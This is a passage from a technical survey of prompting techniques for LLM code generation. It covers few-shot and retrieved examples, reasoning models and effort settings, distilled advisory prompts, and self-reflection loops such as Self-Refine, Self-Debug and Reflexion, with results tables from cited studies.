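This solution is correct, since a meeting that ends at 3 does not clash with one that starts at 3. But it is a misleading example for `merge` because it uses `<` and compares each interval only with its neighbour. A `merge` function built on that loop would check `[4, 5]` against `[2, 3]` and miss that both lie inside `[1, 10]`. A search for similar examples could easily pick this task because it looks very similar to `merge`, with a sorted list of pairs and a comparison of ends.

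The value of an example therefore depends on its source. Without an example, the model chose `<=` six times in ten. Suppose an example from the same project as the tests follows the same convention as they do 90% of the time. A model that copies the example's operator is then right 90% of the time, and the example supplies about half of the 0.97 bits missing from the description. If an example from an unrelated source agrees with the tests only half the time, copying it is worse than having no example.

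### Examples with reasoning

Early evidence suggested that examples mostly show the model what format to use. Kojima and colleagues placed commonsense questions with worked reasoning before arithmetic problems. The examples helped substantially when both were multiple-choice, but much less when the arithmetic problems needed another type of answer. In both cases, the model did better when simply asked to reason step by step, without examples.

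Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion for newer models in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested instruction-tuned models, from Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion, on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH. All their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, even the "zero-shot" ones, which contained no examples.

The researchers first found a fault in the scoring. Widely used GSM8K scoring scripts take the last number in a response as the answer, but the models often put their answer inside a `\boxed{}` command. Examples that ended in "So the answer is ..." raised scores partly because the scripts could then find the answer. When the researchers kept that phrase and replaced the rest of each example with "xxx", some of the gain remained.

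Cheng and colleagues then corrected the scoring for every prompt and gave the models eight examples per problem, chosen in seven ways. In most combinations of model and dataset, the models scored no higher with examples than without them. Changing the number of examples raised scores by about 0.2 points at most. Examples with longer and better reasoning, written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, worked better than traditional ones but rarely beat the prompt without examples. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" barely affected Qwen2.5-72B, which suggests that it made little use of the examples. Older and smaller models, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, did clearly benefit from them.

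These were math tasks with short answers. A program has many more details that an example could influence, such as parameter order and error handling. The result should therefore carry over best to self-contained algorithm problems, where the description already specifies most of those details.

*What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether similar solved problems help, using ordinary solutions with no added reasoning. Four models attempted 362 LeetCode problems, each with five solved problems in the prompt. In Python, Qwen2.5-32B solved 55.3% without examples, 53.6% with random examples, and between 52.5% and 56.6% with similar ones, depending on the search method. Examples with the same LeetCode algorithm label as the target problem did not help either. No gain was statistically significant for any model or search method,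 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored lower with examples under every method.

The models can use an example when it contains the answer. Qwen2.5-32B reached 98.6% when the prompt included the solution to the same problem. However, the models did not apply a method from one problem to another.

### Choosing the examples

A developer can choose examples by hand, usually two to five, and put the same ones in every prompt. The developer has to choose them carefully only once, and can check that each solution is correct and follows the right conventions. However, the same examples cannot suit every task.

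The alternative is to retrieve different examples for each task:

1. The developer collects a store of descriptions paired with working code.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The same model turns the new task into a vector.
4. The program ranks the stored tasks by the angle between their vectors and the new one, and copies the top few into the prompt.

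A simpler method, BM25, ranks examples by the words they share with the new task and gives rare words more weight. An optimiser such as DSPy can also generate examples and choose among them by score.

**Similarity and diversity.** The examples most similar to the task are the most likely to use the right functions, but they may be near-copies of one another. Diversity-based methods pick examples that differ. In *TraceLLM* (2026), two diverse examples gave the best results, but the task was linking software requirements to related documents and code, not writing programs. Cheng and colleagues tested several diversity methods, and none reliably beat using no examples.

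*The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) cites earlier work in which reordering the same examples changed a model's performance from state-of-the-art to random guessing. Li, Chen and colleagues placed the most similar example last, next to the new task, because that order had worked better in previous experiments.

*Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (2026) tested prompts with one to ten task-solution pairs. Three to five pairs made the output slightly more similar to the target code, but adding more sometimes made the results worse. Retrieved examples helped more consistently than fixed ones.

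More input-output examples can also hurt. *FindStatBench* (2026), a benchmark of functions from combinatorics, gave Qwen3-235B zero, one, three or five examples per task. For one classic function, the model wrote the standard ten-line solution with no examples, but with five it wrote a different algorithm that failed on all five. This is a single case, but it shows that more examples can make a model's code worse even when the model doesn't overfit to them.

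**Length.** The `overlaps` example takes fewer than 100 tokens, but retrieved code can be much longer. With five retrieved items, the longest prompts in Li, Chen and colleagues' experiments had about 11,000 tokens for LeetCode and 27,000 for repository tasks. At $5 per million prompt tokens, a 27,000-token prompt would cost 13.5 cents per attempt, more than three times the cost of a whole attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 at a LiveCodeBench problem without reasoning. Most prompts were shorter. Some providers discount a prompt opening they have already processed, which makes fixed examples cheaper than retrieved ones of the same length.

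### When examples do serious damage

The clearest warning comes from Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*. They used true demonstrations, three requirements with their code. One prompt had the same three for every task, and another had the three most similar from a store of 100,000 pairs per language. The tasks were 230 Java and 230 Python functions from CoderEval, a benchmark built from real projects. These are the pass@1 scores in percent at temperature 0, with a short system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's request:

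| Model | Java, no examples | Java, fixed | Java, retrieved | Python, no examples | Python, fixed | Python, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 32.6 | 29.6 | 26.1 | 18.7 | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.6 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37.4 | 7.0 | 17.8 | 23.9 | 23.0 | 25.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.6 | 14.3 | 26.1 | 20.9 | 22.2 | 20.9 |

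With fixed examples in the prompt, the largest Qwen model solved 16 Java tasks, down from 86. Retrieving examples instead recovered some of the loss. Python scores changed by no more than about two points, which is within the noise.

The Java store may explain part of this. It came from CONCODE, a dataset whose common version renames every method to `function` and its arguments to `arg0`, `arg1` and so on. If a model imitates those names, tests that look for the original name fail. This is a conjecture, but it fits a result from Cheng and Mastropaolo. When they added a rule to the system prompt that the code must keep the given signature (the line with the function's name and parameters), the 32B model's score with retrieved examples rose from 17.8% to 30.4%. Adding a rule about invalid inputs and errors raised it to 36.1%, still below the 41.7% the model scored with the same rules and no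 examples.

Prompts with examples scored higher in a few settings. At temperature 1 with the most detailed system prompt, GPT-OSS-20B scored 44.8% with retrieved Java examples and 42.6% without. That difference of five tasks is weak evidence of a benefit, while a loss of 70 tasks out of 230 is strong evidence of harm. It is worth comparing examples with a zero-shot prompt on a sample of real tasks before adding them.

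### Input and output pairs, signatures and personas

*The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest experiment on combining prompt techniques, but it uses "few-shot" to mean input and output pairs for the task itself. Khojah and colleagues considered using solved tasks and decided against it, because developers would find them impractical and choosing the tasks would be difficult. They instead wrote two pairs for each task, one typical and one edge case.

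They took 221 Python functions from CoderEval and switched five techniques on and off in every combination. That made 32 prompts per task and 7,072 in total, which they ran three times each on GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Small 22B. Testing every combination makes it possible to separate the effect of one technique from its interaction with another. The effects were as follows:

| Technique | Tests passed | Similarity to the human-written code | Style warnings |
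|---|---|---|---|
| Two input and output pairs | higher, but not reliably for Mistral | lower, unless the prompt also asks for reasoning | more |
| Function signature | higher | higher | more |
| Chain-of-thought request | no reliable effect | higher for Llama 3, lower for the others | fewer |
| Persona of a careful developer | no reliable effect | higher | fewer |
| List of available packages | no reliable effect | no clear effect | fewer |

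The signature had the largest effect on correctness. For GPT-4o, the best prompt combined it with the two pairs and reached a pass@1 of 57.5%. The worst, with the chain-of-thought request alone, reached 47.1%. This gap of about 23 tasks probably overstates the true difference, because the highest and lowest of 32 scores partly reflect chance.

Combining techniques helped little. A signature and a pair of examples both show how many arguments the function takes and what it returns, so the examples add less once the prompt includes a signature. Adding both the pairs of examples and the reasoning request to the signature gained 0.1 points. Package lists and reasoning requests were among the worst prompts alone but slightly improved results when added to the signature.

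Khojah and colleagues checked style only in functions that passed their tests, so prompts that solved harder tasks were also judged on code that is harder to keep tidy. They argue that the differences are too large for this to explain fully. For example, 71% of GPT-4o's functions lacked a description comment with the pairs alone, compared with 22% with reasoning, persona and packages together. Missing comments are easy to add, though, and no combination made the code more complex than the human-written versions.

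A hand-written pair can also be wrong. In the 2024 preprint's sample prompt, Khojah and colleagues ask for a function that converts nanoseconds to a time, but their example converts 4523605 to "01:15:23.605". That is correct for milliseconds, but 4523605 nanoseconds is less than five thousandths of a second. This may just be a slip, but a model that followed the example over the description would write code that is off by a factor of a million.

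### Which details repair a failed prompt

Midolo, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, started from failures and looked for what was missing. They used GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek Coder V2 on BigCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and worked in four steps:

1. Each model tried each task ten times, and the researchers kept the tasks that it always failed.
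2. The model received its failed code and the test errors, and had up to five rounds to fix the code.
3. If it succeeded, it rewrote the original prompt so that the prompt alone should lead to working code.
4. The researchers ran the new prompt ten times and counted it as repaired if any run passed.

Two people then compared the old and new versions of 627 repaired prompts. Most repairs added several things at once, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

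| Added detail | Share of repaired prompts |
|---|---|
| Steps, formulas or definitions for the algorithm | 57% |
| Format of inputs and outputs | 44% |
| More examples of calls | 24% |
| Conditions the result must meet | 23% |
| Required libraries and what to use them for | 19% |
| Errors to raise | 12% |
| Firmer wording, such as "must" for "should" | 9% |
| Conditions the input must meet | 7% |
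| Consistent names for the same variable | 3% |
| Both branches of a condition spelled out | 1% |

One task asked for a number in binary without saying how to write negative numbers, the same type of gap as with the touching intervals. The repaired prompt specified a minus sign.

The numbers also allow a rough estimate of how many of a model's failures a better prompt could remove. Across the four models, there were 2,369 cases where a model always failed a task, and the procedure repaired 690 of them, or 29%. This estimate assumes that the prompt writer has seen the test errors. Midolo and colleagues discarded prompts that contained code or details that only the tests could reveal, but the distinction is not always clear. One of their examples of a good repair adds the exact axis labels for a plot, which a developer without the tests could hardly have guessed. The shares also measure how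 often a detail appeared in a successful prompt, not how often it caused the success.

A survey of 50 practitioners in the same study suggests that developers underuse examples. Many rated examples as useful, but only 48% said they add them to at least a quarter of their prompts.

### Unfamiliar libraries

Examples should help most where the model's training data contains little about the code it needs to use. For example, a model can't work out the name of a function in a company's private library by reasoning.

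Some of the strongest evidence comes from repository code. Li, Chen and colleagues ran 1,427 tasks from DevEval, a benchmark of functions from real projects, and added five pieces of code from the same project to the prompt. Qwen2.5-32B's pass@1 rose from 15.2% to 36.8%, but only to 16.8% when the pieces were chosen at random. The pieces were not strictly solved tasks, but they helped because they contained the functions the answer had to call and tests that showed the expected output. When the researchers added the names of those functions and one test to the less helpful code retrieved by BM25, the same model's pass@1 rose from 22.2% to 28.7% on a subset of 586 tasks.

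Meaningful names in the example code matter. Li, Chen and colleagues put the correct LeetCode solution in the prompt and changed one feature of it at a time. Removing the indentation lowered Qwen2.5-7B's Python score only from 86.5% to 84.0%, but replacing function and variable names with `function0`, `var0` and so on lowered it to 55.5%. Common but misleading variable names were usually worse than numbered ones. Renaming obscure variables in old code before using it as an example is therefore likely to help.

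Naming a library in the prompt does not ensure that the model uses it correctly. Khojah and colleagues inspected five prompts that listed the packages but still produced import errors, and found that the model had generated nonexistent functions for unfamiliar packages. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a system that searches the web for a library's official documentation, extracts the import lines and short usage examples, and removes outdated or irrelevant material before the model writes any code.

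*To See is Not to Master* (2026) tested few-shot prompts for private libraries. Each prompt included the four requirements most similar to the task, with their solutions, from a synthetic set. These examples raised all 16 scores above the plain model's. Supplying the source code of exactly the functions the task required raised only 4 scores and lowered the other 12. A usage example shows how to call a function, which the model would otherwise have to work out from the source.

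*To See is Not to Master* proposes PriCoder, a method that fine-tunes the model on the same synthetic set. It beat prompting with four examples on all 16 scores. The comparison favours training in one respect, since the fine-tuned model learned from the whole set and the prompted model had only four pairs at a time.

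## Models that reason on their own before answering

Most of the plans and examples so far were given to models that start writing code immediately. A reasoning model first plans, tries alternatives and checks its own work, so what can a written request to think, or a set of solved examples, still add?

### Built-in and requested reasoning

A request such as "Let's think step by step" puts the model's reasoning in its answer, and the prompt can shape those steps.

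Reasoning models are trained to write a reasoning trace between two special markers before answering. Open-weight models such as Qwen3 show the whole trace, while OpenAI shows users only a summary. Developers can set how much the model reasons. GPT-5.6 has six effort levels, from `none` to `max`, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*. Gemini 3 varies its reasoning from prompt to prompt, up to a maximum depth that the developer chooses, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*.

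A reasoning trace, like a plan that the model writes for itself, adds computation but no new information about the tests. The added computation seems to help more with built-in reasoning, probably because developers reward traces that end in correct answers in training. On LiveCodeBench problems, built-in reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's score substantially, whereas other models scored slightly lower on average when they wrote their own plans before the code.

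### The redundancy argument

The case that prompting for reasoning is now redundant has three premises:

1. The model reasons by default.
2. It reasons enough.
3. Added instructions do not disturb its reasoning.

If a model already reasons enough on its own, asking it to think adds nothing. The request is harmless if it doesn't disturb the model's reasoning, but a developer should delete it if it does. The prompt still needs to include the facts the model requires.

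### Does the model reason by default?

Whether a model reasons before answering depends on the model and its settings. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, thinking is always on for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, but off for Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 unless the developer turns it on. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists a `none` reasoning level for the cheaper GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra. Even with thinking on, most of these Claude models answer easy questions directly, though Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply at high effort and above.

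When a model's built-in reasoning is turned off, asking it to reason in the prompt becomes useful again. OpenAI recommended the `none` mode of GPT-5.1 to teams moving from GPT-4.1, and The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* reports that prompts could still push the model towards more careful reasoning in that mode. Anthropic likewise recommends asking Claude to think through the problem when thinking is off. The newest flagship models therefore reason on their own before answering, but many of the cheap, fast configurations that developers use for high volumes of work do not.

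### Does it reason enough?

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, switched the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on and off and ran it five times on 866 Python tasks. HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro extend the older benchmarks with harder problems whose solutions must call the solution to the original problem. BugsInPy consists of real bugs from open-source projects. The scores are the percentage of tasks solved:

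| Benchmark | Tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Runs with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 164 | 71.1 | 76.5 | 2 of 5 |
| MBPP Pro | 374 | 68.1 | 69.5 | 0 of 5 |
| BugsInPy | 328 | 3.5 | 7.9 | 4 of 5 |

Reasoning helped on two of the three benchmarks. On MBPP Pro, the model used a median of over 2,000 reasoning tokens per task, and its gain could be due to chance.

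To find out how much of the reasoning mattered, the researchers cut stored traces from four reasoning models in half and had Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning off, write new answers from what was left. They found no significant drop compared with answers from the full traces, but they ran 180 such tests with a strict correction, so they could easily have missed a real loss of a few points. Still, some traces are clearly longer than necessary. For one HumanEval Pro problem, the model used 7,430 reasoning tokens to produce a 12-line function.

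Smaller models can reason so long that they never answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with an output limit of 32,000 tokens. On the simple tasks of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, most models rarely hit the limit, but one 7B model from Nvidia was still reasoning at the cutoff on 27.7% of them. On harder benchmarks, several models hit the limit on more than half of the tasks. In 94% of these failures, the reasoning had fallen into a loop. The researchers set the models to always pick the most probable token, which tends to encourage loops, so the rates may be lower at normal settings. Larger Qwen3 models hit the limit much less often than smaller ones.

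These models tend to reason for too long, so asking them to think harder is the wrong approach. Prompts that steered the reasoning reduced overflow for some models but not others. Cutting off the reasoning at a fixed limit and having the model answer gave more direct control.

Developers disagree about whether larger models ever need to be told to think harder. Google writes in *Prompt design strategies* that "Think very hard before answering" can improve results on problems that need heavy reasoning, but uses extra tokens. OpenAI tells users of GPT-5.6's pro mode, which spends more computation on each request, that they don't need to ask the model to think harder. The effort setting probably controls thinking more reliably than the prompt does. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 still thought at medium effort and above when told to answer directly.

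### Do added instructions disturb the reasoning?

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, older prompts often specify the process in too much detail because earlier models needed more help, and with GPT-5.5 this can add noise or narrow the model's search. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66% in a sample of internal coding-agent runs, though it calls these figures directional. The edits removed repeated instructions, examples and tool descriptions together, so the gain can't be attributed to dropping requests for reasoning.

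Instructions to check the work can also backfire. Anthropic recommends them for most Claude models but tells developers to remove them for Claude Opus 5, which already verifies its work and checks too much when told to do so. GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than its predecessors to instructions in skill files, which a coding agent reads before it works to learn about a repository or kind of task. OpenAI says that unclear or conflicting guidance in these files may cause the model to stop early. Jin and colleagues measured a loss of about two points when GPT-5 received plans from a smaller model, which also suggests that added guidance can hurt, though the loss could be noise.

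### The first broad test, in 2024

The doubt about old prompting techniques dates from OpenAI's first reasoning models. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, took techniques that other researchers had mostly built for GPT-3.5 and ran them on GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, and on the reasoning model o1-mini. Three of the techniques for code generation run the program and return the results to the model:

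- AgentCoder has one agent write tests and another write the code, which it revises when tests fail.
- Self-collaboration divides the work among an analyst, a coder and a tester.
- LDB splits the program into blocks and shows the model the values of the variables after each one.

The researchers also ran these techniques without the test results and the revisions. The scores are pass@1 on HumanEval, averaged over three runs:

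| Technique | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, no feedback | o1-mini | o1-mini, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 90.4 | – | 93.9 | – |
| Chain-of-thought | 91.5 | – | 94.1 | – |
| AgentCoder | 96.3 | 87.8 | 95.1 | 89.6 |
| Self-collaboration | 90.9 | 90.2 | 95.7 | 94.1 |
| LDB | 94.5 | 91.5 | 96.3 | 94.4 |

Chain-of-thought prompting barely improved either model. But OpenAI prevented o1-mini from writing out its own reasoning, so GPT-4o supplied it. For o1-mini, the experiment therefore tested the effect of a plan from a weaker model rather than the effect of asking the model to think.

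Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from execution feedback and that the wording of the prompts matters little. AgentCoder's results fit this conclusion best, since it solved about 14 fewer tasks with GPT-4o when they removed the feedback. But they removed the extra attempts at the same time, so either change could be responsible. The gains on o1-mini were small, between two and four tasks out of 164.

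In a comparison of o1-mini and GPT-4o, built-in reasoning helped more on problems that took more steps to solve. On sampled problems where o1-mini's summary listed five or more reasoning steps, it did 16.67% better than GPT-4o. On the rest, it did 2.89% better. In one HumanEval problem, the task is to find the smallest path of a given length through a grid of numbers. GPT-4o's solution searched the possible paths one by one and ran out of time, while o1-mini found an efficient algorithm.

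The study's other two tasks are more informative about how prompts affect a reasoning model. In code summarisation, a model describes a function in one sentence and another model rates the description from 1 to 5. All five techniques lowered o1-mini's score in both Java and Python. Asking it to criticise and correct its summary lowered its Java score from 4.23 to 3.76, although the same technique raised GPT-4o's from 4.14 to 4.42. These results are direct evidence that extra instructions can hurt a reasoning model's performance, at least at describing code.

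In translation from Python to Java, by contrast, a single example raised o1-mini's score from 8.5% to 80.3% and GPT-4o's from zero to 77.6%. Without the example, the models often wrote a complete Java class where the tests expected one function, and they could not have worked out the required format by reasoning. An explicit instruction might have worked as well as the example, but the researchers didn't try one.

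### A comparison on GPT-5

*Chain-of-Thought vs. Few-Shot* (2026), a study from Atılım University in Turkey, seems to contradict the redundancy argument. It tested GPT-5 with and without a chain-of-thought request, and with and without examples, on 80 model-generated functions. Chain-of-thought significantly improved accuracy according to both evaluators, but it also lengthened the average response from 167 to 305 tokens and raised the cost. Examples lengthened the average prompt from 51 to 220 tokens and improved accuracy according to only one evaluator.

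There are good reasons to give this result little weight. The model wrote the tasks it answered, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, so the tasks probably suited it and contained few of the unstated conventions found in real projects. The evaluators may also have favoured answers with visible explanations, which would not affect test results. And 167 tokens is very short for a reasoning model's response, so either the count left out GPT-5's hidden reasoning or the model did little of it. If it did little, the request may have helped for the same reason that it helps a model with reasoning switched off. Jin and colleagues found that, on tasks with hidden tests, the bare request changed GPT-5's average by less than a point in either direction.

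### Advice distilled from reasoning

If reasoning fixes the same kinds of mistake again and again, a short prompt might prevent them without the expense of reasoning on every task. Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, tested this idea on four small models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and two versions of Gemma 4. Their method has five steps:

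1. The small model attempts each task twice, with thinking off and with thinking on.
2. A program collects the tasks where only one of the two answers is correct.
3. GPT-5.4-mini receives both answers, the reasoning trace and the correct answer, and suggests why thinking helped or hurt.
4. GPT-5.4 condenses the suggestions into three candidate prompts.
5. The small model tries the candidates on other tasks, and the best one goes to held-out tasks, which played no part in writing or choosing the prompts.

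The winning prompts added only about 56 tokens. Many ask the model to track how values change, work through a concrete example or check edge cases. For the intervals task, this advice might lead a model to try a nested interval and find the missing `max`.

The experiments covered LiveCodeBench for code generation and three tasks about existing programs: predicting an input, an output or an error. With thinking off, the prompts raised the score in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, by 3.5 points on average. The gains on LiveCodeBench were between 2.3 and 4.8 points. With thinking on, reasoning had already made most of the prompts' advice unnecessary. The prompts helped in 12 of 16 combinations, by 1.6 points on average, and lowered some LiveCodeBench scores.

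The advice replaces only part of the reasoning. The two Qwen3 models averaged 16.8 points higher accuracy with full thinking than with the advisory prompt and no thinking, although they used 77% fewer output tokens with the prompt. The Gemma models lost only 1.3 points and used 36% fewer tokens. The advice also usually made answers longer than they were with neither thinking nor advice. This suggests that the prompts work as a targeted chain-of-thought request, with the model reasoning briefly in its answer.

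The prompts helped less when used on other models. With thinking off, a prompt made from a model's own mistakes raised its score by 3.5 points on average, while a prompt made from another model's mistakes raised it by 1.3. On LiveCodeBench, prompts from another model raised scores by 2.7 points, compared with 3.6 for a model's own, but on input and output prediction they lowered scores by 0.7. Prompts from the larger Gemma model raised the smaller one's score by 4.2 points, while prompts from the smaller model lowered the larger one's by 2.4.

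Faisal and colleagues found that a model given another model's prompt solved 47% of the tasks that it alone had failed, but only 21% of those that both models had failed. They had expected prompts to transfer best between models that fail on the same tasks. Tasks that both models fail are probably harder. Each model also had only one attempt per task, so some of the failures by one model alone were due to chance, and a second attempt could have fixed them without the borrowed prompt.

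GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, did about as well on average in the same study, but its prompts added about 700 tokens and scored significantly lower on LiveCodeBench for three of the four models. All four models are small, so the gains may not carry over to larger ones.

### What the developers advise

The companies that sell reasoning models mostly agree that step-by-step prompts are usually unnecessary. In *Reasoning best practices*, written for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI advises developers to "Avoid chain-of-thought prompts" and warns that they can sometimes hurt performance. For GPT-5.5, it advises against step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". Anthropic writes that "think thoroughly" often works better than a hand-written plan. Google considers it "generally not necessary" to have Gemini 2.5 and 3 models lay out their reasoning in the response, though a template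 on the same page ends with a reminder to think step by step. In its *Thinking prompting guide*, Google recommends starting with general instructions and adding steps only if the first attempt fails.

On examples they differ:

- OpenAI recommends "Try zero shot first, then few shot if needed", and warns that examples that don't match the instructions may produce poor results.
- Anthropic recommends examples even with thinking on, each with a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer.
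- Google recommends that developers "always include few-shot examples".

Most of this advice comes without published experiments, and Google's advice on examples is general guidance for all its models. The three companies disagree less than they seem to, because all of them describe examples as a way to show the form of the output. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI suggests keeping examples that encode a product requirement or fix a measured problem.

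### What the prompt still has to supply

When built-in reasoning is on, developers can usually leave out requests to think, lists of steps and reminders to consider edge cases. If the model reasons too little or too much, the effort setting is the first thing to change. When reasoning is off, these instructions are worth testing again.

If the prompt doesn't say whether a range includes its endpoint, a reasoning model can spend thousands of tokens choosing between `<=` and `<` and still have to guess. The prompt has to state such conventions, along with private library functions and the format that a test script expects.

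An acceptance criterion, such as a test case in which touching intervals merge, supplies the missing convention and gives the model something to check its draft against while it reasons. Anthropic suggests asking the model to verify its answer against stated test criteria, again with Opus 5 as the exception.

A developer who doesn't know every convention in advance can tell the model to ask about them. OpenAI advises telling GPT-5.6 when an important ambiguity should lead it to ask a question. HumanEval and LiveCodeBench have no user to answer, so a model that stopped to ask would fail the task, and pass@1 can't measure how much this instruction helps.

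## Self-reflection: revising code after a first attempt

Plans and solved examples do their work before the model has written any code. Self-reflection starts afterwards, when there is a program to look at. It is a loop with four steps:

1. The model generates a program from the task description.
2. The model criticises the program, with or without evidence from running it.
3. The model revises the program in the light of the criticism.
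4. The loop stops when the criticism finds no fault, when the program passes its tests, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The result depends mostly on what the model sees in step 2. In the simplest version, it sees only the task and its own code. It can also see the results of running the code on tests it wrote itself, or on trusted tests, which come from someone who knows what the program should do, such as the user or a project's maintainers.

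### One faulty draft, three sources of evidence

Suppose the first draft for the intervals task has both of the faults from the earlier examples:

```python
def merge(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start < merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = end
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

It omits the `max`, and it uses `<` where the hidden tests need `<=`.

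The model may well find the missing `max` by rereading its code, since it only has to work through one nested pair of intervals and notice that the result has shrunk. Rereading can't show it that `<` is wrong, because the description is still vague about touching intervals.

With self-written tests, the model might write that `merge([[1, 10], [2, 3]])` should return `[[1, 10]]`. The program returns `[[1, 3]]`, and the mismatch exposes the bug even if the model would have overlooked it on a second reading. For touching intervals, however, the model has to decide the expected answer itself. If it wrote `<` because it takes "overlapping" to exclude a shared endpoint, it will probably write a test in which the two intervals stay separate, and the faulty draft will pass.

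A trusted test in which `merge([[1, 3], [3, 5]])` returns `[[1, 5]]` establishes that intervals sharing an endpoint should be merged. The draft fails this test, and the error message provides the 0.97 bits of information missing from the description.

### Self-Refine, Self-Debug and Reflexion

The usual forms of this loop come from three papers from the spring of 2023. In the simplest, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes the draft, the feedback and the revision, with a separate few-shot prompt for each. The feedback has to be specific, pointing to a place in the output, and actionable, naming a change. In one example, the draft adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n+1)/2, which the revision then uses. Each round includes the earlier drafts and feedback, and the process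 stops after at most four rounds.

The gains depended heavily on the task. GPT-4 sped up 27.3% of programs in one attempt and 36.0% after repeated feedback and revision, and its score for making code more readable rose from 27.4 to 56.2. On school-level maths problems, it only went from 92.9% to 93.1%. A slow loop or a variable called `x` is visible in the code, but a wrong maths answer usually looks much like a right one. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on the maths answers was that everything looked good. When Madaan and colleagues used an outside source to flag the wrong answers, the gain in maths rose to more than five points.

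*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adds execution to self-reflection. Its method, Self-Debug, runs the program, has the model explain its code line by line, and combines the explanation with the test results into a feedback message. The explanation step imitates "rubber duck debugging", in which a programmer finds a bug by explaining the code aloud to a toy duck. In another version, the model writes out the values it predicts each line would produce. The model generates this trace itself too, so it can be wrong.

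*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model write a short note after each failed attempt about what went wrong and what to do differently. The prompt for the next attempt includes the last one to three notes. (The optimiser GEPA uses similar notes to rewrite a reusable prompt.) For programming, the model writes its own unit tests to decide whether an attempt has failed, so the benchmark's tests stay hidden until the end and the score still counts as pass@1. Reflexion scored 91% on HumanEval, compared with 80% for GPT-4, the previous best. The difference is about 18 tasks, too many to be noise. But Reflexion could write several programs per task and run tests on each, while the 80% came from one program per task.

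### Why rereading is weak

A model's criticism of its own draft, like a plan it writes for itself, can add computation but no new information. Unlike a plan, criticism can also lead the model to abandon a correct program.

Let p be the share of tasks that the first attempt solves. Suppose the review turns a share a of the wrong answers into right ones, and a share b of the right answers into wrong ones. The score then changes by

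$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b,$$

so the review helps only if a/b is greater than p/(1−p). For a model that is right 60% of the time, repairs have to be 1.5 times as likely as breakages. At 95.5%, they have to be about 21 times as likely. Better models therefore need much better judgement to gain anything from a review.

The choice between `<=` and `<` is a simple example because the model can't determine which one is right. It writes `<=` in six out of ten first drafts. If the review makes it switch operators in a share f of all cases, regardless of which one it wrote first, the share of programs with `<=` becomes 0.6 − 0.2f. With f at 20%, that share falls four points to 56%, and the review takes at least one extra call to the model.

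Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured this kind of harm on maths, commonsense and general knowledge questions, though not on code. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, up to two times. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on the first two:

| Model | Question set | First answer | After one review | After two |
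|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Maths (GSM8K) | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | Maths (GSM8K) | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Maths (GSM8K) | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Commonsense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | Commonsense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

GPT-4 answered 200 sampled maths questions and got 191 right. After it revised its answers, 178 were right, so it must have changed at least 13 correct answers to incorrect ones.

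Earlier studies had reported gains from the same kind of prompt. Huang and colleagues traced those gains to the stopping rule. The loops had checked each answer against the correct one and stopped as soon as it matched, so they never changed a correct answer to a wrong one and the score could not fall. When Huang and colleagues used the same rule, GPT-4's maths score rose to 97.5%. But the rule works only when the correct answers are already known, and in that case the model isn't needed.

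The wording of the review prompt affects how much accuracy is lost. GPT-4-Turbo's maths score fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one review when it was prompted to report any serious problems it could find. When it was prompted only to verify its answer and explain, the score fell to 91.0%, one fewer correct answer than before the review. Asking for faults seems to make the model more likely to find some.

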